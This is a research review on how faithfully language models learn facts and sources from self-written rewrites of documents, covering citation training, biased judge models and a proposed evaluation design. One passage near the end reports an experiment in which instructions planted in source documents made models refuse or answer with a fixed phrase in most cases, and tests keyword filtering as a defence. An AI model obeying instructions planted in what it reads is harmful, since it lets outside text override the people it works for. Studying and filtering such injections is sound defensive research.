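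Even in the usual practice, however, the prior can pull the result toward the expected value twice, once in writing and again in learning. With the earlier figure of 100, an expected value of 60 and a weight of 0.9 on the input at each step, the rewrites average 96. A learner that sees a single rewrite giving 96 would answer 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 60, or 92.4. With 100 rewrites, random errors largely cancel out, which raises the learner's weight to about 0.999 and its answer to almost 96. Adding rewrites can therefore remove most of the error from learning, but recovering the remaining 4 points requires more accurate rewrites.

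This calculation treats training as Bayesian estimation, which it resembles only roughly, and the weights are invented. To measure them, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on parallel rewrites and another on serial rewrites of the same surprising documents, then compare what each copy learned with the source. No published study seems to have done this.

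## Can the model say where it learned a fact?

A model may learn a fact accurately but be unable to name the document it came from. People have the same difficulty, and psychologists have described in detail how people try to solve it.

### How people identify the source of a memory

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the *source monitoring framework*, which most later research uses. According to this framework, a memory usually has no label of its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, times and places, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. The two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People make more mistakes about a memory's source when the possible sources are similar.

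Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, describe a mistake that resembles a bad implication in a rewrite. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often later remember hearing that he broke it. They probably inferred the break while listening and then mistook the inference for part of the sentence.

People usually remember material better when they produce it themselves, but the effect on their memory for its source varies. In *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms*, participants recognised 88% of the items they had produced and 65% of those the experimenter had supplied. They identified the source about equally well in both cases, at 82% and 84%.

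Jurica and Shimamura (1999), in *Monitoring item and source information*, found that producing material worsened memory for the source. Their participants answered questions from some faces on a screen and read statements from others, and they had more trouble remembering who had asked a question than who had made a statement. But the person who asks a question may be harder to remember whether or not the participant produces an answer. Geghman and Multhaup (2004), in *How generation affects source memory*, also point out that the test didn't cover the answers participants had produced. When Geghman and Multhaup tested participants on material the participants had produced, producing it improved memory for the source.

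Reworking other people's material causes a clearer problem, because people then mistake more of it for their own. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four take turns suggesting unusual uses for objects such as a brick. The students then pictured some of the ideas and wrote three improvements to each of several others. A week later, they tried to recall only their own ideas. In the first experiment, the 27 students claimed an average of 0.26 of the 12 ideas from other people in each condition if they had done nothing more with them, 0.50 if they had pictured them, and about 1.4 if they had improved them. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, found the same pattern when students had a financial reason to avoid such mistakes.

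Sharing the work with a chatbot has a similar effect. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people thought of ideas and then wrote a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot's help at each stage. A week later, they were worst at identifying the source of an idea when the chatbot had helped with only one stage. If it had helped with the idea but not the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. A drop that large would take someone from being right 90% of the time to about 31%.

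A model that rewrites a document also puts someone else's content into its own words, so these results are a reason to look for similar confusion in models. They don't show how it would arise, because a person may remember the effort of improving an idea, but a model's weights keep no record of who wrote its training text unless the text includes that information.

### Three questions about one fact

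Suppose the ferry passage comes from a guide called "Getting to Halvern". Someone who learns a fact about the ferry from a trained model might want to know which document it came from, whether the document stated it or the model inferred it, and who in the document asserted it. A rewrite can remove the answer to each of these questions before training begins.

| What the reader wants to know | Rewrite that removes the answer | What is missing |
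|---|---|---|
| Which document the fact came from | The Halvern ferry stops for the summer. | The title, "Getting to Halvern" |
| Whether the document stated it | The Halvern ferry does not sail in midsummer. | A sign that this is an inference |
| Who asserted it | The Halvern ferry lost money in 2024. | The *Halvern Courier* |

The first two rewrites are accurate, and a check for unsupported statements would pass both. But a model trained only on sentences like these would have to guess the missing information. Also training on the original passage, as SEAL does, gives the model a chance to learn about the *Courier*, but it doesn't help with the title unless someone adds the title to the passage.

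A rewrite can easily keep all of this. For example, it could say, "According to 'Getting to Halvern', the ferry stops for the summer. It therefore presumably doesn't sail in midsummer," where "therefore" marks the inference. Each piece of information needs its own wording, because a model could learn the guide's title and still present the newspaper's report as the guide's own claim.

### The first models trained to cite

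Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe their work as the first attempt to make a model cite the documents it was trained on. They made 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people, such as where they studied or worked. Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document had an identifier built from the first three letters of people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

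The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach it to answer and add an identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half. During the test, they restricted the identifiers it could produce to ones that existed.

The result depended heavily on where the identifier appeared in the training text. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely cited the right document. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions. The researchers suggest that putting the identifier at the end teaches the model to produce it after reading the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact.

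Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the end of the document could also work, if the model learned to recite the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the identifier. This would avoid the repetition but make every answer longer.

Learning a fact was partly separate from learning its source. When random eight-digit identifiers replaced surnames, correct answers rose to 95.9% but correct citations fell to 39.8%. Copying facts into other training documents also helped the model answer more questions correctly, but it did not improve citations. Citations improved only when the training text included versions of the same document with the sentences in a different order.

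Developers often pack several documents into one long training sequence to save computing time, which lets the model use the text of one document when predicting the next. Khalifa and colleagues found that this severely damaged citation, because the model connected identifiers with facts from neighbouring documents. They had to block the model from using other documents in the sequence when predicting each one.

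These documents were each a few sentences written from templates, and even among them, those with more facts were harder to cite. Real documents are much longer and state facts in less regular ways.

### Naming the document in the rewrites

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this with real documents. They collected about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, and used each document's title as its identifier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these documents in several ways.

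The simplest method, *passive indexing*, adds the title to the end of each stretch of text. The other, *active indexing*, also trains the model on rewrites that name the document. These work in two directions:

- From title to fact. A question names a document and asks about a person or concept in it, and the answer gives details from the text.
- From fact to title. A writer model receives related passages from several documents and produces a question that draws on them, with an answer that cites a title after each statement.

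The rewrites totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the length of the original text. Afterwards, every version of the model had the same kind of training in answering questions with citations. As in Khalifa and colleagues' test, the model could choose only from existing titles.

The table shows *citation precision*. For the scientific papers and invented documents, this is the share of citations that name the document the question was based on. For the other two tests, it is the share of citations whose documents support the claim, as judged by another model.

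| Test and type of document | No training on the documents | Title added at the end | Rewrites in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| ELI5, web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| SciQAG, scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| RepliQA, invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The largest gain, 30.2 percentage points, was on the scientific papers. The accuracy of the model's answers hardly changed on that test, from 65.7 to 66.6, so the model learned a lot from the rewrites about where facts came from but few new facts. On the invented documents, whose facts it couldn't have known beforehand, its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.9%.

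Rewrites from fact to title helped more than rewrites from title to fact, which makes sense because the test also goes from fact to title. On the scientific papers, fact-to-title rewrites alone gave 30.8%, compared with 23.6% for the other direction. The 23.6% is still far above the 2.4% from adding titles alone, so training in one direction also helped in the other. In Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity experiment, there was almost no such transfer. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Huang and colleagues later trained every model to cite.

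Another experiment on the invented documents shows why adding titles fails. The researchers gave models different amounts of information and checked how often the models ranked the correct title first.

| What the model received | Title added at the end | The same, with more repetition | Rewrites in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
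| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With enough repetition, a model could usually give a document's title when shown its exact full text, but it became slightly worse at naming the document when a question paraphrased a fact from it. Accuracy dropped much less between the two tasks for models trained on the rewrites. This drop resembles a result from Jang and colleagues, whose model could recall made-up capitals in a familiar sentence but not in a list.

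Huang and colleagues also combined passive indexing with varied rewrites made using Yang and colleagues' method. On the invented documents, these models cited less accurately than those trained with active indexing. The paper shows this comparison only as a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to state. Repeating the original text gave no benefit. With active indexing, citation was still improving when the rewrites reached 16 times the length of the original text.

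The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the document, because the active rewrites are also in question-and-answer form, like the test. Some even place citations the way the test requires. A fairer comparison would use the same question-answer pairs with and without titles.

Models might also guess titles from the subject of a question. The 20.0% for Wikipedia without any training on the collection suggests they sometimes do, since a Wikipedia title is often the name of the person or thing the question is about. It may also reflect titles the model remembered from its original training. To check how much guessing mattered on the invented documents, Huang and colleagues measured how closely each title resembled the question and answer. On average, 207 of the 6,822 titles resembled them more closely than the correct title did. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title was easiest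 to guess and still 40.0% when it was hardest, so the model was not relying on guessing alone.

Even so, most citations in the main tests were wrong. Larger models did better than smaller ones when trained this way, but without it, even a strong model like GPT-4.1 scored 0.0% for its citations of the scientific papers, despite scoring 93.0 for its answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers couldn't restrict it to the list of titles.

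Other models wrote these rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn sources from its own. Naming documents can also make errors look reliable. If a rewrite wrongly states that, according to "Getting to Halvern", the ferry runs in summer, the model can learn the false claim along with the citation. Huang and colleagues filtered out pairs with invalid titles, which were about 5% of the pairs that combined several documents, but that check can't catch a valid title attached to a claim its document doesn't support.

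### Does it matter who made the claim?

If the model cited "Getting to Halvern" for the ferry's loss in 2024, it would still leave out the *Courier*. Two papers from 2023 show that models can use information about sources when the training text includes it.

*Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots from two invented news sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source attached, each matching one of the two sources. In some versions of the experiment, these descriptions matched one source more often, which made it the more reliable of the two. When tested on the other chatbots, the models tended to follow that source.

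*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes a related effect over two rounds of training. In the first round, a model could learn which of two markers went with useful statements. In the second, it learned new statements more fully if they had that marker. The differences were small but statistically significant.

So a rewrite that drops "according to the *Halvern Courier*" may change how much the model learns from the claim. But neither experiment tested whether the model could later name a claim's source. A model might give more weight to "TechNews" during training and still be unable to say which facts it learned there.

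### Can a model recognise its own words?

A model can separate its inferences from the document's statements only if it knows which parts of its knowledge it wrote itself. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested a simpler form of this ability, using a task from research on human source monitoring. In some trials, a model received two words and had to repeat the second one. In others, it received one word and made up the second. It then had to identify whether the second word came from the user or from itself.

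In the first experiment, all six models correctly identified every word they had produced. Each word was still in the conversation when the question came, so the models could look it up instead of remembering it. A model that labels every word as its own would also get a perfect score on the words it produced. The models did tend to label words as their own, and one of them correctly identified only 47.9% of the user's words in one version of the task.

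In the second experiment, the models completed a series of word pairs before answering any questions about who had supplied each word, still within one conversation. On average, they now identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's. Without feedback, most models could hardly tell their own words from the user's and tended to attribute words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 misidentified all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the others, and newer models may do better still.

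Neither experiment changed the models' weights, so the results reveal little about knowledge gained in training. In a conversation, markers show who wrote each turn, and a model can in principle go back and check, but fine-tuning text doesn't stay available to check. If a rewrite has no label, nothing in training distinguishes it from text a person wrote. The model might later recognise the style as its own, but that wouldn't show whether the source text also made the claim.

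### When a correct citation is not the cause

Suppose a model answers that children pay less on the Halvern ferry and cites the guide "Getting to Halvern". The citation is correct because the guide supports the answer. However, the model would probably have given the same answer if it had never trained on the guide, since most ferries charge children less. Anyone can check whether a document supports an answer by reading both. But to show that the guide caused the answer, researchers would have to find out how the model would answer without training on it, for instance by training another copy on everything except the guide and its rewrites.

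In Huang and colleagues' results, the model that was trained to cite but didn't get the training on the documents still got 20.0% of its Wikipedia citations right, so those correct citations can't have come from that training. Active indexing trains a model to produce a title along with a fact, so the title is also something the model has learned. If every rewrite of the guide carried the wrong title, we would expect the model to cite that title just as readily, even though the facts came from the guide.

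Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models respond when asked directly where an answer came from. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?". After the model answered, they asked whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. The model attributed the answer "Paris" to the document when the document named Paris as the capital, and to its own knowledge when the document was about snow.

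A model could produce these replies about the source by rereading the document and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers removed or replaced the document after the model had answered. The replies never changed, even though the model could read and quote the replacement.

The researchers then looked at the *key-value cache*, the internal results that a model stores as it processes text and reuses for later words. They took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run into the other. In every case they tested, the model's reply about the source then matched the run that the stored results came from, even though the words of the answer and the document in the prompt hadn't changed. The reply evidently depends on information stored in the cache while the model was answering.

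Those traces may record only that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such replies are accurate in general. Their method also can't identify a document the model trained on earlier, because the cache covers only the current conversation. When someone asks about the ferry, only the weights remain from training, and everything learned in training counts as the model's own knowledge.

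Tracing an answer to its source from outside the model is also difficult. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that when the prompt overlaps with what the model already knew, existing methods perform near chance at telling which one an answer came from. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes tracing a fact to its source in the training data as an open research question. Some tools search the training data for text that resembles the answer. They can find supporting documents, but the model may have learned the fact from many of them, or from a document that words it quite differently.

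### Stated or inferred?

No study seems to have tested whether a model can separate statements from a document it trained on from inferences it learned along with them. Afendulev and colleagues come closest, but their models chose between a document in the prompt and their stored knowledge. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using examples that force a model to rely on one or the other. Under either distinction, a fact from "Getting to Halvern" and a conclusion from one of its rewrites would both count as stored knowledge.

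Citation training doesn't settle this either. Some of Huang and colleagues' rewrites combine passages from several documents. A title after a statement doesn't show whether the document states it or only helps to support it. A model could therefore cite the right guide for a valid inference but wrongly present the inference as a quotation from the guide.

An experiment could test this with a single conclusion, such as that the Halvern ferry doesn't sail in midsummer. One copy of a model would train on rewrites that say the guide states this, and another on rewrites that mark it as an inference. If both copies then answered that the guide states it, the marking would have had no effect. That outcome is plausible, since in *Believe It or Not* even a notice at the start of every document did little to weaken most false beliefs. But that paper measured what the model believed, and a model can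 believe a conclusion and still answer correctly that the document never stated it.

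## How can fidelity be measured and improved?

No published study seems to have followed a document's facts from the source text, through a model's own rewrites, to the model's answers after training, while also recording what the model expected beforehand. The test proposed below would do this by combining methods that researchers have already used separately.

### A proposed test

The model must not have seen the documents before. Recent news can meet this condition, as it did in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment. Invented documents are better because researchers can choose which facts will be surprising. They can also write the documents in pairs, such as a winter and a summer version of the ferry passage.

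The researchers would split each document into single claims and write a short-answer question for each. Before training, they would ask the model every question, say, 20 times. If it nearly always answers that children pay less, the claim about fares agrees with the model's prior. If it nearly always answers that the ferry runs in summer, the claim about winter contradicts that prior. If it gives the new pier a different name each time, a claim about the pier's name is neutral.

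They would then compare five conditions. The first four each train a fresh copy of the model, and the last trains nothing.

| Condition | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source text only | Unchecked self-written rewrites | How much rewriting helps |
| Unchecked self-written rewrites | Checked self-written rewrites | How much harm errors in the rewrites do |
| Checked self-written rewrites | Document in the prompt | How much the model loses in training and answering |
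| Another writer's rewrites, also checked | Checked self-written rewrites | Whether it matters who wrote them |
| Document in the prompt, no training | None | How well the model can read the document |

The comparisons are valid only if the conditions are otherwise alike. Every condition with rewrites should use the same amount of training text, and the other writer should be about as capable as the model. Whoever checks the rewrites should correct faulty sentences instead of deleting them, because deleting them would also lower coverage. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar design. It removes incorrect claims from documents written by people or models, fine-tunes models on the remaining claims and measures how often they hallucinate. In the proposed test, a claim would count as incorrect if it disagreed with the source text, even if it were true.

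### Sorting the wrong answers

Each wrong answer would go into one of three groups. Suppose that, according to the source, a ferry runs in winter. If the model answers "only in spring" and that claim appears in some of its rewrites, it has repeated an error from the rewrites. If it answers "in summer", which was its earlier answer and appears in no rewrite, it has returned to that earlier answer. If it answers "only on Tuesdays", which matches neither the rewrites nor its earlier answer, it has made some other error, such as mixing up two ferries.

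*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) sorts answers in much the same way. A judge model decides whether each answer matches what the tested model already knew, the conflicting information it was given, or neither. Refusals usually count as neither. For short answers such as "winter", a simple program could do most of this sorting.

The first two groups overlap whenever the model writes its own expectation into the rewrites. If some rewrites contain "summer" and the trained model answers "summer", the answer fits both groups. In the checked condition, the rewrites never contain "summer", so if the model still gives that answer, the rewrites can't be the cause.

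Even then, the model may have failed to learn the fact and guessed as before. The error rate on neutral claims shows how often that happens. Suppose that after training on checked rewrites, the model gets 30% of the neutral claims wrong and 45% of the contradicting ones. Failure to learn would explain 30 of the 45 points, and the other 15 would suggest that the prior interferes. Testing the model again after training it on unrelated documents would show whether it also reverts to its earlier answers on facts it had learned.

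### How many claims would it take?

For a share *p* measured on *n* claims, the usual 95% margin of error is

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

With 200 claims and a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. That is enough to tell a good method from a poor one, but the test would split the claims into three groups of about 67. The difference between a score of 30% in one group and 45% in another would then have a margin of about 16 points, so the test could easily miss a real effect of 15 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 700 claims in each group. Claims from the same document also tend to succeed or fail together, so many short documents would be better than a few long ones.

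### How facts get lost along the way

A fact survives only if a rewrite includes it, states it correctly and leaves the model able to recall it. Suppose coverage is 90%, the rewrites state 95% of the covered facts correctly, and the model recalls 70% of what they state correctly. The share of the source's facts that survives is

*0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.60*

In a made-up example of 1,000 facts, 100 are missing from the training text, 45 are misstated in it, and the model fails to recall about 256 of the rest. The figures of 100 and 45 are close to the better results from the checks on real rewrites.

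| Improvement | Share of facts that survives |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Every covered fact is correct | 63% |
| Every fact is covered | 67% |
| The model recalls every correct fact | 86% |

This share alone understates the value of checking the rewrites, because learning a fact wrongly is a different problem from failing to recall it. If the model recalls false statements at the same rate as true ones, it will have learned about 32 of the 45 false versions and may state them with confidence. Better recall would make the model repeat more of these errors, while better checking would prevent them.

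The multiplication assumes that each fact appears in only one rewrite and that all facts are equally likely to survive. For a claim that contradicts the prior, the rewrites may be right only 70% of the time and recall may be 60%, which leaves 38%.

### What a single score hides

A model can score 90% and still get every surprising fact wrong, if only one fact in ten is surprising. Two models with the same score can also need different remedies. Imagine two models that each get 120 of 200 claims right:

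| The 80 wrong answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an error in the rewrites | 60 | 5 |
| Return to the earlier answer | 10 | 60 |
| Neither | 10 | 15 |

The first model's rewrites need to be more accurate. The second model had accurate rewrites but didn't learn from them, so it may need more of them or more varied ones.

One of Yamamoto and Kawahara's examples shows how the same grade can cover errors of different severity. After training on paraphrases alone, the model said that Fujii Kaze had topped the charts in six countries, which the article says of another act, Creepy Nuts, and made up chart positions in the United States, Britain and France. At a later stage of training, its answer contained everything the question asked for, plus one unsupported claim about a six-week run at number one. The grader marked both answers incorrect.

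Short answers don't reveal added claims, so the test should also ask for a summary and count its unsupported claims, as Yang and colleagues did for EntiGraph. It should include questions that the document doesn't answer, such as how much a ticket costs, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

### Choosing the sentence in advance

One way to keep a model from skipping a sentence is to tell it to write about that sentence. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this on the documents into which they had scattered a worthless block of web code. In one version, the model wrote four questions at a time, each about a different aspect of the passage. In another, it wrote each question about a target sentence and was given the preceding text only as background. The table shows the share of questions that were about the block, averaged over six models.

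| How the model chose what to ask | Cartridges paper | Patient records | Other research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Four different questions at a time | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| One target sentence per question | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Target sentences therefore improved at least the subject matter of the rewrites. The researchers didn't train a model on these questions, so nobody has shown that target sentences improve the trained model. The researchers also measured attention to the block rather than coverage of the real text, though giving every sentence its own question should raise coverage too.

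Alimaskina and colleagues acknowledge that a question about one sentence can miss a connection between distant parts of the document. Such connections seem to account for part of EntiGraph's success. The model also sees only the text before its target, so it will miss any exception that comes later in the document.

The same researchers tested a remedy for the answering step. They inserted short instructions into the documents, such as an order to refuse or to reply with a fixed phrase, and the models obeyed them in 87.7% of their answers on average. Deleting sentences and paragraphs that matched a list of suspicious words and patterns cut this to 12.6% without removing any clean text. Asking a model to find the instructions cut it only to 66.3%. Here too, the researchers showed an improvement in the rewrites but did not test a model trained on them. Word lists might also do worse on a software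 manual, which is full of legitimate instructions.

### Keeping the source text in the training mix

Another way to make sure no fact goes missing is to train on the source text along with the rewrites, as SEAL does. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), summarising earlier work on synthetic data, notes that generated examples should supplement human text, not replace it. That advice is general, though, and no study seems to have compared the fidelity of a model trained on rewrites alone with that of one trained on the same rewrites plus the source.

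In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence. They trained a small model to continue web pages safely by having a judge pick the best and worst of several continuations. The safety score was 91.1 when the choices included the page's original continuation as well as 16 by the model, and 88.9 without the original. The gain is small, and safety differs from fidelity, since the safest continuation of an offensive page is often unfaithful to it.

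Simple arithmetic suggests that one copy of the source text can't offset an error that most rewrites share. Suppose 40 of 50 rewrites have the ferry running in summer and 10 correctly have it running in winter. Adding the source once raises the correct share from 20% to 22%. It would take 31 copies for "winter" to outnumber "summer", and a model learns little from word-for-word repetition. Including the source in the training data can't improve the rewrites, and its effect on the trained model's fidelity is unknown. It is still a sensible precaution against omissions, because it adds little text when the rewrites are hundreds of times as long.

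### Showing the source to the judge

Most large-scale methods use a model as a judge to filter their training text, but the judge isn't always given the source. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by giving judges 3,507 chatbot replies already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. The judges were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The largest judge scored 0.614 when it checked each reply against the exact passage behind it, 0.590 when it used a passage found afterwards by search, and 0.184 when it rated general quality without a source. The last comparison is a little unfair, because rating quality is a different task from checking faithfulness. The smallest judge scored slightly higher with the searched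 passage than with the exact one.

They also came closest to comparing checked with unchecked rewrites. Three sizes of Qwen3 wrote question-answer pairs from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. Each pair had to pass two checks, one for support in its source passage and one for general quality. The researchers trained a 4B model on the pairs and scored from 0 to 1 how closely its answers matched the wording of reference answers.

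| Writer | No checks | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.523 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.573 | 0.576 |

Checking helped the model that learned from the weakest writer, but only a little. For the other two writers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that the differences may be noise. Using a better writer helped much more than checking a poor writer's work. Matching words is a weak test of fidelity, though, because "the ferry runs all summer" and "the ferry runs all winter" differ by only one word but mean different things. The figures also combine the two checks, so they don't show the effect of the source check alone.

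Tan and colleagues give stronger evidence of an effect on the trained model. Their 1.4B model was given the start of a web page and wrote 16 continuations of 128 tokens each. GPT-OSS-120B compared each one with the page's real continuation and scored it 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. It also rated each continuation's general quality. Training then favoured the best continuation over the worst. The model's average score on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, but only to 43.6 when training rewarded quality alone.

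The same judge graded most of those tests, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, the gains were smaller but still clear, from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other.

These results don't show that such a judge would improve learning from rewrites. The factuality runs used no rewrites, and the model wasn't learning a particular document. The judge's instructions also let it accept statements based on general knowledge, so it could pass "the ferry carries passengers across a lake in summer" because lake ferries generally do.

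Tan and colleagues also had judges check 200 examples for hallucinations, with and without seeing the original continuation. GPT-OSS-120B found no hallucination in 26.0% of the model's continuations when it couldn't see the original, and in 11.8% when it could. With a 70B Llama model as the judge, the share fell from 59.0% to 20.2%. Without a reference, GPT-OSS-120B also suspected or found hallucinations in 48% of the original web text. So a judge that can't see the original may both pass invented statements and reject genuine ones.

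With the original in view, GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 5.6% to 41.8% across five versions. A 90% pass rate for rewrites therefore means little unless the researchers have also tested the filter on known errors.

### Checks on web-scale rewrites

Developers who rewrite text for training models from scratch sometimes check the rewrites too. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes using a model to rephrase knowledge-rich text in various styles and from various perspectives. Long documents are split into short pieces, which the model rewrites in order, with earlier text in view, to avoid shortening the documents. A fidelity check then compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source.

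The team tested the rephrasing on an early version of the model, using SimpleQA's factual questions.

| Training text | Passes through it | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.9% |

These scores show that rephrasing helped the trained model, but not whether the check contributed. The account of the method doesn't include the number of passages that failed the check or a comparison of checked and unchecked rephrasings, so it provides no evidence that the check improved either the rewrites or the trained model. The team lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the problems still to solve.

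Comparing overall meaning can also miss individual errors. The REWIRE rewrite that added a claim about transfusions still counted as highly similar to its source, and changing one season in a long passage about a ferry would hardly alter its overall meaning. Checking each claim separately would be slower but more likely to catch such errors.

*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a filter for billions of question-answer pairs. A small judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5, and only pairs that score at least 4 stay in the training data. In practice, the filter also removes some answers with no basis in the source. But the scale measures whether an answer addresses the question, so "The ferry runs in summer" could score well as an answer to when the ferry runs, even if it misstates the source.

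### When the judge shares the writer's prior

The simplest way to check self-generated rewrites is to have the same model judge them, but it may miss its own errors. If it changed "winter" to "summer" because lake ferries usually run in summer, it may accept the change for the same reason when it checks the rewrite. Using a different model helps only if that model doesn't have the same bias, and models trained on much the same web pages may well share it.

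In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle a source they disagree with. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. In some cases they had replaced the reference with a wrong answer, but the judge still only had to compare the two answers.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8%, about chance, with random replacements. With plausible replacements, which are more like the surprising facts in a real document, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges' main error was rejecting candidate answers that matched the new reference. This problem almost vanished when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could do the task. Clearer instructions and worked examples didn't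 solve the problem.

Better judges may solve much of this problem. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the tests. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests instead that stronger models could be more biased as judges, and also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge in a small hand-checked sample. GPT-5's results are better evidence because they come from an actual judging task.

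A biased judge can be worse than no judge. Suppose a model writes 100 rewrites of the sentence about the ferry's season, and 60 correctly say winter while 40 say summer. A judge that reads the source carefully removes 90% of the wrong rewrites and 5% of the correct ones, which raises the share of correct rewrites from 60% to about 93%. A judge that shares the writing model's prior removes 30% of the wrong rewrites and 50% of the correct ones, which lowers the share to about 52%.

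| | Winter (correct) | Summer (wrong) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After the careful judge | 57 | 4 | 93% |
| After the biased judge | 30 | 28 | 52% |

The percentages are invented, but any filter makes the training text less accurate if it removes a larger share of the correct rewrites than of the wrong ones. This is most likely for facts that contradict the model's prior, which are the facts the model most needs to learn from the document. The filter could still look useful overall, because it would work well on the many facts the model expected.

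Researchers can test a judge for bias before they rely on it. They could show it the winter and summer versions of the ferry passage, each with one rewrite that says "winter" and one that says "summer". A judge that follows the source will accept only the rewrite that matches each version. A judge that follows its prior will accept "summer" and reject "winter" with both versions. If a judge makes many more mistakes on the winter version, people will have to check the surprising claims themselves or use a program that looks for the exact names, numbers and dates.
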